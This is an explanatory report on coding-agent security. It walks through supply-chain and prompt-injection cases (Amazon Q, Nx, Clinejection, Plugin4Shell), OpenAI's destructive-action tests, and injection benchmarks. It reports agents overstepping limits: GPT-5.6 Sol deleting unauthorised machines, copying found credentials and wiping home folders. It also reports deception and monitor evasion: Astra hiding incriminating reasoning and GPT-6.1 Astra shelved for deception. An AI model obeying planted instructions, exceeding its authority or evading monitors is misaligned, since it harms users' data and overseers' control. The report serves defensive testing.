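Dummy credentials and network logs are also standard security tools, but testers have to repeat each run and report a rate because the model can behave differently each time. At agentjacking's 85% success rate, two independent runs would have had a 98% chance of showing at least one hijack. A tester would still have had to think of error reports as a source of attacks.

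Tests of 0DIN's attack should also use a DNS record that holds a harmless value on the first run and a harmful one on a later run, with the repository unchanged. A product that stores its first approval, or a scanner that has already passed the project, may then let the later run through.

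## Coding assistants hijacked through extensions and packages

Developers have some reason to distrust a repository they have just downloaded, but less reason to distrust an extension or package that they chose themselves and that updates automatically. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with such a component before it reaches its users. Intruders did this to Amazon Q Developer, Nx and Cline between July 2025 and February 2026, and the Nx attack did by far the most damage. Plugin4Shell, from September 2026, is a demonstration by researchers.

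### Amazon Q Developer ships an instruction to delete everything (July 2025)

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant with an extension for the editor VS Code. On 13 July 2025, an outsider added code to the extension's public repository, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The code contained a prompt telling Amazon's command-line agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then released the code to users in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

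AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token in the extension's automated build system that had more permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to commit code, which the release process included automatically. BeyondMachines instead blames a careless process for accepting pull requests from strangers. Both may be right if a pull request gave the intruder access to the token, but AWS's bulletin doesn't explain how the intruder got it.

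The extension had nearly one million installs. That figure covers all versions, and AWS has not said how many people installed 1.84.0.

AWS says the code did no damage because of a syntax error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* reports that the code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the agent. Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check this, so it is better evidence than a company's assurance about its private logs. Because of the error, no model received the prompt, so the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed.

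In its bulletin of 23 July, AWS described an "attempted" code change and said it had not affected end users. In the revised bulletin of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that Amazon had distributed the code. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". An attacker with that motive might have broken the code on purpose, but nobody has established this.

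### Nx malware uses developers' own AI tools (August 2025)

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, has 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that on 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx to npm. *s1ngularity*, a blog post that cites Nx's advisory, traces the breach to a GitHub workflow that handled pull request titles unsafely. The attackers used this workflow to steal a publishing token.

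An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. According to Digitpatrox, the script in Nx targeted Linux and macOS computers and looked for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. SecurityWeek reports that the script also edited the victim's terminal settings so that opening a new terminal would shut down the computer.

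The script also checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with approvals turned off and prompted them to find sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine. The malware's prompt arrived where the user's own request would normally go, so the model could judge it only by its content. In an indirect injection, the harness can at least identify the text as coming from an email or a file.

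Reports differ on the size of the theft. Hive Pro reports more than 1,700 affected users, over 20,000 stolen files and at least 6,700 exposed private repositories. Digitpatrox reports 2,180 affected GitHub accounts. The higher count probably includes a second wave, in which attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, has the best available figures on the AI tools. It cites the security firm Wiz as finding at least one such tool on about half of the compromised machines. Theft through the tools succeeded in under 25% of cases, partly because models refused. If the 25% refers to machines that had a tool, the method worked on fewer than one in eight of all compromised machines. The post doesn't separate refusals from other failures, such as a tool that wasn't logged in, or give rates for each product.

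Refusals probably reduced the harm only a little, because the script also searched for credentials itself. Tighter permissions inside the AI tools would also have helped only a little, since the malware already ran with the developer's full access. Nobody appears to have published how many secrets the attackers obtained only through an AI tool.

The security firm StepSecurity, quoted by SecurityWeek, calls the Nx compromise the first known case in which attackers used developers' AI assistants as tools for a supply-chain attack. It does seem to be the first known success, but the Amazon Q intruder had tried something similar six weeks earlier.

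### An issue title and an unauthorised Cline release (February 2026)

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers set up Claude Code to answer new GitHub issues automatically. The agent could run shell commands, as Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains for the company. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that this could give a stranger control of Cline's releases. adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, his own account, describes the route:

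1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains instructions. The workflow puts the title directly into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent follows the instructions and runs the attacker's code on a temporary machine. The code can't change Cline's repository from there.
3. The machine shares a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker replaces files in the cache.
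4. The nightly job loads the replaced files, which steal its publishing tokens. The same tokens can publish ordinary releases.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. He doesn't say how many attempts he made. The two accounts together give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
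| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, and gets no reply from Cline to this or to three later attempts |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes, but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous email to Khan claims to have working Cline credentials, and he forwards the claim |
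| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced every publishing token |
| 17 February | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with the old npm token. Cline replaces it about eight hours later |

The unauthorised version of Cline CLI differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email the same month. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Some downloads may have come from automated systems, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected.

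Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that Cline's editor extensions were safe, so the known harm is unwanted software on a few thousand machines at most. OpenClaw can act on a user's files and accounts once someone sets it up, so his claim that it poses no security risk is too generous. Whoever held the token could just as easily have published malware like Nx's.

Nobody has shown that the intruder started with an issue title. Khan calls it "the most obvious path" but says the entry point is unclear, and Cline hasn't identified a malicious issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The release did come then, but the break-in was probably earlier, because Cline had removed the workflow on 9 February. The failed jobs suggest that the intruder got in around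 the end of January, while Khan's report was unanswered. If so, publishing the flaw didn't cause the theft, and a prompt reply to his first message would probably have prevented it.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked fingerprint (September 2026)

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI can all install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where each plugin's code is stored. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version. Once someone has reviewed that version, the agent should install only that code.

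On 17 September 2026, the firm Air Security reported that all four agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Git lets people give a branch (a separate line of changes) almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash, and can use the branch when a commit has the same name. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar name clash at a different step. Constantin describes a one-line fix that compares the downloaded version with the pin and stops if they differ.

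The fault was in the harness's ordinary installation code, which ran without any input from the model. No model was deceived, so even one that resisted every prompt injection would not have made users any safer.

Air Security calls the flaw zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the faulty step runs again whenever the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version. The malicious code can therefore reach people who installed the plugin long before the update.

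Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 in June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. GitHub says its platform already blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which, such as Bitbucket, allow these names. The researchers have the better argument, because Copilot's users need protection wherever a plugin is stored. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no Copilot fix as of 27 September.

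Google won't fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. It recommends its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. Switching avoids the problem, but Antigravity's users still need another way to confirm that a plugin hasn't changed since its review.

Air Security built working attacks on all four agents, but none of these reports describes a real victim. The firm sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says the flaw did not affect. It also reports finding 925 agent skills, a kind of add-on, that someone had taken over from their original maintainers. This suggests that attackers can often get control of a repository. But the firm's claim that the whole chain is "proven end to end" is overstated, since it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning flaw separately.

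### Checking releases and downloads

Amazon's malicious prompt was in the extension's own repository, so the published package would have matched its source. To stop it, Amazon needed a second person to approve each change before release, and a build token that couldn't commit code. Cline's extra command was only in the published package, so a script that compares every new package with its source would have flagged it. Cline ran such a comparison on its other releases after the incident. The same script would probably have caught Nx's malware, because those attackers also published with a stolen token.

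Cline now publishes to npm only through an official workflow, which attaches a signed record of the source commit and uses no long-lived token. That prevents a repeat of the February release. It wouldn't stop an attacker who altered files inside the official workflow, so Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

Cline relied on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. It could have discovered its mistake by trying to use the old token, and its procedure now requires testing the actual credential.

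To test for Plugin4Shell, a vendor needs a Git server that allows misleading branch names and a plugin with two harmless versions that each leave a different marker file. The vendor pins one version, gives a branch containing the other a conflicting name, installs the plugin, and checks which marker appears. It then moves the pin and checks again after a background update. One run of each case is enough because no model is involved. Tests using only plugins hosted on GitHub would have missed the flaw in three of the four agents, because GitHub rejects the misleading names. None of the vendors appears to have said what it tested.

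Delaying updates gives customers some protection. In May 2026, attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a poisoned VS Code extension, according to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026). The day before GitHub disclosed this, someone briefly put a backdoor in another extension, Nx Console, which had 2.2 million installs. The community noticed within 11 minutes, but many machines could have updated by then. A one-day delay would have protected users from that backdoor and from the Cline release that was available for eight hours.

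It would also delay security fixes. A company could install those immediately, but only if it can recognise them. Digital Matters found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the plugin fix, so a customer who read them would have had no reason to update quickly.

### Testing an agent with destructive text from a trusted component

Model tests are relevant only when an attack depends on an agent following the attacker's instructions, as with Amazon Q's prompt, the AI search in Nx and the first step of Khan's attack on Cline. They can't detect an overly broad token, a package with an extra installation command, or a plugin that doesn't match its pin, so those failures need ordinary supply-chain checks.

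A test based on Amazon Q and Nx would use a throwaway machine and a simulated cloud account, both filled with invented data and dummy keys.

1. Install a harmless extension that starts the agent and passes it text, as the Amazon Q code tried to do. In some runs the text asks the agent to delete everything, and in others to collect the keys.
2. Deliver the same text in other ways, such as in a plugin's instructions or a package's installation messages.
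3. Run each case with approvals on and off, because the Nx malware turned them off.
4. Compare the files and cloud resources with a saved copy, and check whether any keys have left the machine.

Some test runs should include a legitimate extension that deletes temporary files, and the agent should allow the deletion. The agent should ask the user before wiping a whole account, even if the request comes from software the user installed. The tester should also record whether a failed attack ended in a refusal or a technical error, which the published Nx figures don't show. Wang, Alam and colleagues have since tested current models on rebuilt cases involving untrusted components.

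Even if agents rarely obeyed malicious prompts, the risk would still be worrying because a malicious update reaches many people at once. If 100,000 developers had installed a working version of the malicious prompt in Amazon's extension and the agent had obeyed it in 0.1% of cases, it would have wiped about 100 machines. Giving the agent cloud credentials that can't delete anything would protect the cloud resources, but not the files on the developer's computer.

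## Release tests of obedience and destructive actions

The agents that deleted Replit's and PocketOS's databases did so during ordinary work, without being attacked. To predict such failures, a developer has to measure how often its model does damage under those conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced a test of this on 18 November, four months after the Replit deletion.

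### Overwriting a user's work

A coding agent often works in a folder where a person is editing the same files. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. A request such as "reset the branch" is risky here because the Git command for it can also discard work the user hasn't saved to the project's history. Codex's sandbox doesn't prevent this because, by default, it confines edits to the project folder, where the user's work is.

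OpenAI first changed the agent's training so that a simulated user made conflicting edits during tasks, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI tests for the same behaviour by planting a user's changes and data in a coding task and scoring how well the agent avoids overwriting them. Because the test resembles the training, an agent that scores well may still cause other kinds of destruction. OpenAI doesn't state in the cards how many tasks the test contains or how it decides that an agent has destroyed something.

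In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* added a harder test, in which the agent works for a long time and must then undo its own changes while keeping the user's changes intact.

| Model | Date of card | Ordinary test: destruction avoided | Long test: user's work preserved | Long test: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Scored in November 2025 | 0.66 | – | – |
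| GPT-5.1-Codex | Scored in November 2025 | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | – | – |
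| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | – | – |

The score on the ordinary test rose most after OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), from 0.76 to 0.88. Part of that rise may have come from a prompt, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had also added text to its command-line tool telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and that it trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. A customer who ran an earlier model in a different harness, without that prompt, might have had worse results than the card suggested.

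Small differences between versions probably mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in April and 0.88 when OpenAI reported it again in July.

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the ordinary test but worse on the long one, where it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. Its February card describes only the ordinary test, so customers didn't learn of the weakness until a month later. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the long test, so the 8% is not an estimate for everyday use, but it does suggest that a good result on short tasks is poor evidence about long ones. The GPT-5.6 card's section on destructive actions gives no long-test scores, so it isn't clear whether the improvement continued.

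The July card also scores whether an agent completes the task correctly without overwriting data, since an agent could avoid overwrites by doing nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on this second measure. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol left the user's data alone but failed the task in 39% of runs (0.83 − 0.44).

### What these tests leave out

As OpenAI describes them, neither test includes an explicit prohibition like Lemkin's code freeze, a stray credential like the one in PocketOS's files, or a live database that the task doesn't mention. OpenAI also doesn't say in the cards whether the long sessions involve compaction, although it writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model trained to keep working across several compacted contexts.

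Two independent benchmarks test some of these behaviors. Chen's *Governance Decay* tests whether agents still follow rules after compaction, and *MCPHunt*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, tests whether they pass on credentials they come across. Agents often failed both. The models and tasks differ from OpenAI's, but the results suggest that a model that is careful with a user's edits can still break a rule that compaction has removed or pass on a credential it finds.

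OpenAI separately tests whether a model operating a computer asks for confirmation before it acts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that need confirmation. The model receives the confirmation policy in its system message, so these scores measure obedience to a written instruction. Given the 0.93 score, a user who depends on being asked should want the harness to enforce confirmation.

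### Replaying real work with a new model

A test can only include hazards that its designers thought of. To find others, OpenAI takes real coding sessions by its own staff, cuts each one off partway, and has the new model continue. A second model simulates the tools' responses, so nothing the new model does affects real systems. A monitor model grades the new model's final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

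OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 showed more low-level misbehaviour. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored users' limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Lemkin and Yue had complained of similar behaviour.

The monitor caught 97.6% of clear level 3 examples but only 69% of borderline ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the models differently from customers, so the rates describe internal risk better than external risk.

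The same method predicted more level 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed working folders. In another, it searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to a different machine to restart a job, much as the PocketOS agent had used a token it found.

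OpenAI attributes this behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It listed the problem among the six most important facts about the release and advised users to supervise the model on long tasks, but noted that the absolute rates remained low.

### One failure in 10,000

A rate of 0.01% is one in 10,000. If each session has that chance of a serious failure and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 test runs is

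1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

If an agent fails in one of every 10,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need to run about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million customer sessions would produce about 100 failures.

OpenAI's 0.01% rate of serious failures is per turn, and a session usually has several turns. If a typical session had ten turns, each with the same risk, about one session in 1,000 would include a serious failure. Many of these failures would not be deletions, because level 3 also includes actions such as disabling a monitoring system.

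These rates are far below Sol's 17% failure rate on the ordinary test because that test deliberately creates a conflict every time. Suppose the user's edits get in the agent's way in one of every 1,000 real sessions, and the agent then overwrites them 17% of the time. It would overwrite edits in about one session in 6,000. A developer can't calculate either rate from the other without knowing how often such conflicts arise in real sessions.

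More runs also help less than the formula suggests if failures cluster in particular situations, as Wang, Alam and colleagues found. A fault might occur almost every time in one rare situation and never elsewhere, and a test that left out that situation would miss the fault however many times it was run.

### GPT-5.6 deletes users' home folders (July 2026)

Customers soon reported failures of this kind. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, and that developer Bruno Lemos said GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his entire production database. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is dated 12 July, three days after the system card.

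Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex, explained the file deletions in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". Most often, the user had given Codex full access, with the sandbox and automatic review turned off. The model then tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen if the change didn't take effect and the model later deleted whatever HOME pointed to.

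OpenAI confirmed that the files were deleted, so the harm was real. The case of Lemos's database is less certain. Sottiaux's explanation covers personal folders, where a production database would not normally be stored, so that deletion may have had another cause.

OpenAI's overwrite test was unlikely to reveal the fault because it checks for damage to the user's changes within a task. The fault might have appeared in the replayed sessions, but only if the model changed HOME in some of them. The monitor would also have had difficulty detecting it, since it relies largely on the model's written reasoning, and a model that deletes the wrong folder by accident may describe its plan as clearing up temporary files.

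A better test would run Codex with full access on a throwaway machine with marked files in the personal folder, give it many kinds of task that need temporary folders, and then compare the disk with a copy saved beforehand. The Decoder reports OpenAI's view that the deletions should not happen even with full access. That seems right, since few people who turn off a sandbox expect to lose their personal files, so testers have reason to include this mode even if they consider it the user's own risk. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and said it would steer users towards safer modes.

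The default sandbox would have blocked these deletions because the personal folder lies outside the project. OpenAI had correctly found in its tests, and published, that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take destructive actions. Users who had turned off the sandbox had little protection beyond that warning.

### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes new tests of whether a model keeps to the actions and systems the user has permitted. OpenAI reports that Astra does this better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol.

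A sample of that size would very probably include a one-in-10,000 failure, but it is small for comparing two models on failures that rare. Sol would produce about five such failures on average and a model twice as safe would produce two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is more convincing if the flags also cover more common kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, the drop in flags could be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them, so the effect may be small. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

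On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had behaved deceptively in internal tests and had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI does not appear to have published the tests' design or the failure rates, so outsiders can't compare Astra with Sol, which the company released despite a known tendency to exceed instructions.

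The different outcome may mean that GPT-6.1 Astra failed much more often, or that OpenAI had become stricter over the summer. By September the company required models of this class to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. If the failures were frequent, even a small test would have found them, so the case is weak evidence that release tests can catch rare failures.

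OpenAI has since published a card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which its *Deployment safety* lists as an addendum. In the GPT-5.6 family, Terra was the name of the lower-cost model. The card's title alone doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra has the same faults as the shelved model or how OpenAI tested for them.

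## Release tests of resistance to prompt injection

Tests for prompt injection measure whether an outsider can make an agent do something the user never asked for, unlike OpenAI's tests for destructive actions, which measure what an agent does by accident. Testers report the result as an attack success rate. The same model can score under 4% on one test and over 50% on another, so the rate means little unless the reader knows how the tester produced it.

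### How a test produces an attack success rate

*AgentDojo* (2024) is an early example that researchers still use. It simulates an office with email, calendar and files, a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how it works, and a typical case goes like this:

1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader.
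2. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The instruction sits inside realistic text, in a place where a stranger could have put it.
3. The agent works until it considers the task finished.
4. A program inspects the simulated accounts. If the calendar has reached the server, the attack succeeded.

The original benchmark had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, so 63 successful attacks would give an attack success rate of 10%.

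A low attack rate can also mean that the agent is unable to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that can't use the email tool will never leak anything through it. AgentDojo therefore gives the agent the attacker's task as if the user had requested it, to check whether the agent can do it. Testers can also use AgentDojo to count how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. *StepGuard* (2026) measures the attack rate and the completed tasks in this way for a guard model, a second model that checks each tool call before it runs.

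The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple. No AgentDojo scores for the newest flagship models appear to be public, and OpenAI and Anthropic now report other tests. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them, and AgentDojo's original attacks may also have become too easy.

### What the latest system cards report

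The table lists the main published figures. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat (in articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8), Schneier and The Decoder. The OpenAI figures come from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
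| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | – | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | – | 3.7% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | 27.0% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, 0.21% succeeded against Astra and 3.77% against Sol.

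Safeguards here are protections the developer adds around the model, such as a classifier that looks for injected text. They made a large difference in the browser but a much smaller one when Opus 4.6 operated a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts.

Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. However, its summary adds that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them the company's most robust models so far on the external benchmark.

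Google publishes less. Its model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat, and Google does not appear to have published any for Gemini 4, so customers who want them have to rely on outside testers.

### Why figures from different cards don't compare

Two developers report different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier, gives 20.0%, while OpenAI's card for Astra gives 27.0%. The cards came out less than two months apart. A customer who took Sol's score from one card and Opus 5's from the other would misjudge the gap between the two models.

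Several things could explain the difference. The benchmark may have changed between the two cards, since OpenAI's version draws on contests from the first and second quarters of 2026. The companies may have used different safeguards or reasoning settings. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

The system being tested also differs between cards. In the Fable 5.1 tests, a classifier could block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic tested it this way because users' requests will be handled the same way, which makes the result more realistic. But the score is for two models and a classifier together, so Fable 5.1 may score differently without the classifier.

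Sol's 3.77% on OpenAI's own test is the average success rate per attack, whereas its 27.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% chance per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 15, so the smaller number doesn't show better resistance.

Even the ranking of models can change between tests. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than Sol on OpenAI's automated attacks, with rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They did worse than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card. Comparisons within one card are more reliable because the developer usually ran the models under similar conditions.

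### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same collection of attacks on every model. It is easy to repeat and compares models on equal terms, but the attacks become outdated. An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and revises the attack, as Radware's researchers did when their first ShadowLeak emails failed. Adaptive attackers have defeated most published defences, including many that had done well against fixed attacks.

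The Gray Swan benchmark falls between the two. People wrote its attacks in public contests, where they could keep trying until something worked, and the firm then selected from the results. In one contest, Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. The rate was similar in an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where just over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded. The benchmark built from those attacks had a success rate close to 100% because it left out most of the failed attempts.

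A new model then faces attacks that people developed against older ones, so nobody in those contests could look for Astra's particular weaknesses. Its 8.5% rate therefore probably understates how often a skilled attacker who could work on Astra itself would succeed, even though the test allows 15 attempts. The contest's scoring also lowers the rate because an attack counted only if the agent hid it from the user, although telling users afterwards that their files have gone to a stranger does little to help them.

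OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. GPT-Red can produce many new attacks, but OpenAI also used it to train Astra to resist them. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. Astra's card doesn't describe using a held-out attacker to test indirect injection.

This may explain why Astra's improvement looks much larger on OpenAI's own test. Astra's rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's on that test, but about a third of Sol's on the outside Gray Swan benchmark. The Gray Swan result is the better guide to how Astra will handle unfamiliar attacks.

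In another test in the same card, OpenAI repeatedly revised the setup to provoke bad behaviour. It gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board that already contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI made the revisions while watching Sol, the test would suit Sol's weaknesses better than Astra's, and Astra's result would be weaker evidence that it resists prompt injection.

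### Longer tasks and helpful instructions

In a short test, the agent reads a few messages, and the planted instruction is unrelated to the user's request. Real tasks may involve dozens of documents and tool calls, which give an attacker more places to plant text and more actions to request that look like a normal part of the work.

Real documents also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as the steps for installing a program. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could do well on a simple test but would be of little use to a developer setting up a project. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard*, therefore includes helpful third-party instructions, along with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. This setup is closer to the conditions of attacks such as agentjacking.

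Security firms report high failure rates in tests based on office work. In August 2026, Cohen and Segal tested eight models for the security firm Alice on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed most of them (*ENT-IPI Bench*, 2026). These failures can't be attributed to realistic tasks alone, because the attacks also differ from those in the developers' tests. Measuring the effect of task length would require planting the same attack in a short and a long version of the same task.

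### FrontierBreach

In November 2026, the security firm PromptArmor, which had earlier demonstrated leaks in Slack AI and Rovo, published *FrontierBreach*, the broadest recent comparison. It adds attacks to GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and models them on attacks the firm's researchers have found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while exposed to a planted instruction to leak data or install ransomware.

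Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models. PromptArmor later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the lowest rate.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
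| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

The average across the 21 models gives Grok 4.5 the same weight as Astra, so it depends heavily on which models PromptArmor included. The individual rates are more useful because people use specific models.

The intervals show the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of tests. If PromptArmor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate on tests of this kind. Chance could explain the difference between Astra and Opus 5 and the difference between the two Gemini models, but the difference between Sol and each of these four is too large for chance to explain.

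The intervals may be too narrow. All the rates are multiples of 1/210, and the intervals are about as wide as they would be for 200 independent results. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5". If that means 42 cases run five times each, the runs aren't independent, because an attack that succeeds once against a model will often succeed again. In the extreme case, all five runs of each case would agree, leaving only 42 independent results. The interval for Opus 5 would then be about 9 percentage points either side of 10%, which would still separate it from Grok 4.5 but hardly from the other leading models.

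PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so high rates help its business. It also advertises the benchmark's success against leading models, which suggests that it chose attacks for their effectiveness. Its rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a real attack would work. Developers have the opposite incentive, to choose tests on which their models look safe. Sol's rates of 3.77% on OpenAI's test and 33.3% on PromptArmor's are consistent with these incentives, but the difference in method could also explain the gap.

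### Progress and its limits

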